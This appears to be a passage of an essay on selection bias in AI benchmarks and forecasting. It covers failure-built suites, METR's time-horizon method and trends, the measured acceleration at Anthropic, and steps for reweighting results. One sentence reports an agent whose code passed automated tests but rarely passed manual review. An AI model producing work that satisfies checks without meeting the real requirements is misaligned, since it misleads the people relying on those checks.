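Keeping the same tasks doesn't guarantee a constant bias. Suppose half the tasks in the population are easy and half are hard, but three quarters of the tasks in the suite are easy:

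| Year | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Population average | Suite average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% | 90% | 95% |

The population average rises by 40 points each year. The suite average rises by 50 points and then by only 30, because the agents have run out of easy tasks to improve on, so progress seems to slow down even though the suite hasn't changed.

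Changing the selection rule can distort the trend further. If the designers dropped the easy tasks after the second year, the reported score would rise from 65% to 80%, a gain of 15 points when the true gain was 40.

### Suites built from failures

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. It tries each task once and fails 50. A designer who wants a hard test keeps those 50, so the model's recorded score on the new suite is zero. An equally able model then tries them and solves about 25. The score has risen from 0 to about 50% without any progress in ability, because the first model failed those tasks by chance.

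Real tasks differ in difficulty, so some failures do repeat. A task that the model solves with probability p has a chance of 1 − p of entering the suite. The expected score on a retest is therefore

E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p] = m − V / (1 − m)

where m is the average success rate over all the original tasks and V is the variance of the success rates between tasks. If every task has the same success rate, V is zero and the score jumps all the way to m. If the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, the retest score stays at zero.

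As an intermediate case, suppose the model solves 50 tasks 80% of the time and another 50 tasks 20% of the time. Here m is 0.5 and V is 0.09, so the retest score is 0.5 − 0.09/0.5, or 32%. The suite understates the model's level by 50 points before the retest and still by 18 points after it.

Suppose a better model solves the easier tasks 90% of the time and the harder ones 60%. Its average over all 100 tasks is 75%, a true gain of 25 points. On the suite of failures, which contains about ten easier tasks and 40 harder ones, it scores 66%, an apparent gain of 66 points over the recorded zero. Of these, 32 come from luck, and the other 34 are real progress on tasks where this model happened to improve more than average.

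Luck may play a smaller part in practice. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed repeated attempts by 26 AI models at 228 software tasks. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome. A simple statistical model that predicts success from task length and treats attempts as independent would put that figure at about 60%. A model that fails one of these tasks is therefore fairly likely to fail it again, though a designer still has to retest the original model to find out how likely.

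A critic who collects a model's failures and concludes that it is weak makes the same error as a company that collects its successes, but in the opposite direction. In the example with 80% and 20% tasks, the model's true average is 50%. It would score 100% on the collected successes by construction and 68% on a retest, while on the collected failures it would score 0% and then 32%. If the next model solves a third of the critic's list, people may take this as rapid progress, although the old model might have done the same on a second attempt.

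Sometimes a study's participants select the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an attempt to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers withheld work they expected AI to speed up, so the measured benefit was probably too small.

### How METR measures a trend

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces probably the best-known trend in AI forecasting. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the model takes.

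METR has software engineers attempt each task, usually about four times, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks in a later version, it had no valid measurements and used an expert's estimate instead. It then fits a curve for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human in minutes, and α and β are numbers fitted to the model's results. The chance is 50% where log₂(t) equals α/β. With α = 6 and β = 1, the 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes, while the 80% horizon is only about 25 minutes. A forecast about work that must be done reliably should therefore start from a much shorter horizon than the 50% horizon.

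*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes how METR chose the original 170 tasks. The tasks covered software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and METR intended them to represent work that could help with AI research. A program could score every task, so the set left out work whose quality only a person can judge.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, and warns that the speed-up could be an artefact of testing mostly on code. But it also notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Understanding AI lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which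 is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months.

### A firm slope and an uncertain level

In METR's data, for example, the trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with different treatments of the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

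The slope could still be biased if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, because those tasks would then seem shorter than they are for a typical engineer. The horizons of recent models depend on the harder tasks, so they would be underestimated, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

Equal steps on METR's scale may also represent unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. When they estimated ability directly from the models' successes and failures, the result followed METR's published trend almost exactly after rescaling. The overall trend therefore holds, but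 extending it to tasks of weeks or months is risky because difficulty may not keep rising with length at the same rate.

METR has since extended the suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

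Adding long tasks would lower an average score, but it needn't lower a time horizon, because the fitted curve takes length into account. The horizon can still shift if the new tasks differ from the old ones in ways other than length. A four-hour task with vague instructions may be harder for a model than a four-hour task with a test suite. METR would have to run older models on the new tasks as well to tell whether a shift came from the tasks or from the models.

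### Other kinds of task

Time horizons work less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. A 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found that human time was also a poor predictor of AI success across a wide range of economically relevant work. Models may still do well on these tasks, but knowing that a task takes a person two hours is little help in predicting whether a model can do it.

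Software tasks are also harder for agents when a person judges the result. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an agent that worked on a small set of real software tasks. Its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes similar gaps in the latest models. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But models are improving at this kind of work. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

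### Twice as fast on well-specified tasks

METR's study of Anthropic shows how results on some tasks are used as evidence about a whole class of tasks. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company in 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up its research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concludes that on well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and answers, Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely partly on METR's judgement.

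The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

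METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. If the earlier scores were understated, Anthropic's trend would start too low and look too steep. The choice of models matters as well as the choice of tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

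The restriction to well-specified tasks is easy to overlook. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year ago. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates in a forecast about AI research as a whole. They now all expect that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In August, the most bullish of them had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

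Small changes in the measured pace can make a large difference to such forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so in a simple model their labour must speed up by the square of that, roughly 6 to 9 times. With the estimate of 1.4 times instead of 2, the same reasoning gives 1.6 to 1.8 times for algorithms and about 2.6 to 3.2 times for labour. A 30% lower measured pace therefore cuts the implied speed-up of researchers by more than half.

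### Do well-specified tasks predict wider ability?

Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. All of these should help with open-ended work. Different measures also tend to agree, which would be surprising if each captured only a narrow skill. AI research also contains many well-specified tasks, such as making code run faster, and progress on those can speed up the research as a whole even if models still have poor judgement about what to study.

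The main objection is that automatic grading makes a task easier both to include in a benchmark and to train on. This makes the covariance between performance and inclusion positive in the formula for selection bias. If developers rely more on such training each year, the covariance grows, and performance rises faster on benchmark tasks than on work in general. Agreement between suites can't rule this out when all of them use automatic grading. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* checks for a speed-up using measures that include Epoch's own index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks.

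Data from real work suggest a large gap between the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks and those AI reaches in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, so the extrapolations would be wrong about the trend as well as the level.

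Internal data are also selected, because employees choose which tasks to give the models. If they choose harder tasks as the models improve, success rates on real work will understate progress. Nobody has yet measured this effect well enough to correct for it, so Naam's ratios are probably better treated as a warning about the level of capability than as an exact discount.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that the relationship between any benchmark score and what people care about could take almost any shape. For an autopilot, only the last fraction of a per cent of reliability may matter, while for scientific breakthroughs even a low success rate could be transformative. A forecaster therefore needs to decide what success rate the predicted use requires.

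Progress on well-specified tasks is good evidence that models are also improving at open-ended ones, as the evaluation-design results suggest, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast they are improving. A forecast of automated mathematics or coding can rely heavily on this progress. A forecast of fully automated research also depends on models' judgement, for which METR has only a few tasks and no established trend.

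### Adjusting a forecast when the selection rule is known

1. Write down the target population of the forecast, and the success rate that would count. "Most week-long software projects, at 80%" is specific enough to check.
2. Reweight the results. If each environment i had a chance sᵢ of inclusion and the agent scored pᵢ on it, the corrected average is Σ(pᵢ/sᵢ) / Σ(1/sᵢ). Take a report with three easy tasks for every hard one, scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and inclusion chances of 0.9 and 0.3. Its average of 0.65 becomes 0.50, the true value.
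3. Handle excluded tasks separately. Reweighting can't recover tasks that had no chance of inclusion, such as those without automatic grading. For these, use results from a separate test or give a range.
4. Retest old models if the designers selected on failure. Use the old model's fresh score as the baseline, never its recorded zero.
5. If the suite has changed, run several old and new models on both versions. Measure growth only between scores from the same version.
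6. Convert any error in level into a delay. If the benchmark horizon is c times the horizon on real work, the delay is log₂(c) times the doubling time.

Suppose a model has an 80% horizon of 16 hours on a benchmark, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 40 hours on real work. These are the waiting times with no discount and with Naam's ratio of 33 for OpenAI:

| Real-work horizon today | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
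|---|---|---|
| Same as the benchmark | 5 months | 9 months |
| 33 times shorter | 25 months | 45 months |

Even a 33-fold error in level adds only about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace. The error in trend matters more as the forecast gets longer, because each doubling takes three months longer at the slower pace.

### When nobody has disclosed the rule

Without a selection rule, a forecaster doesn't know each environment's chance of being included, so can't use those chances to correct the results. The forecaster can still calculate the lowest and highest possible pass rates by assuming the agent fails or passes all the missing environments. For a trend, it is safer to use only environments that appear in every year's results, and to check how the slope changes when any one suite or developer is left out. It is more honest to use METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 as an input than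 1.9 alone.

The direction of the bias is often easier to guess than its size. Results from a company's announcement probably overstate an agent's general capability, while a critic's list of failures or a suite built to defeat current models probably understates it. Averaging the two won't necessarily remove the bias, because the errors may differ in size.

A small random sample of the work being forecast can be more useful than another large benchmark. Someone forecasting the automation of a company's software work could draw 20 tasks at random from last month's completed projects, have a model attempt them, and have reviewers judge the solutions without knowing which came from the model. The standard error of the model's success rate would be at most about 11 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a model that can do most of the work from one that can do a fifth of it.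 Repeating the draw every few months, and also running the original model on each new sample, would show how much of any change comes from better models and how much from different work.
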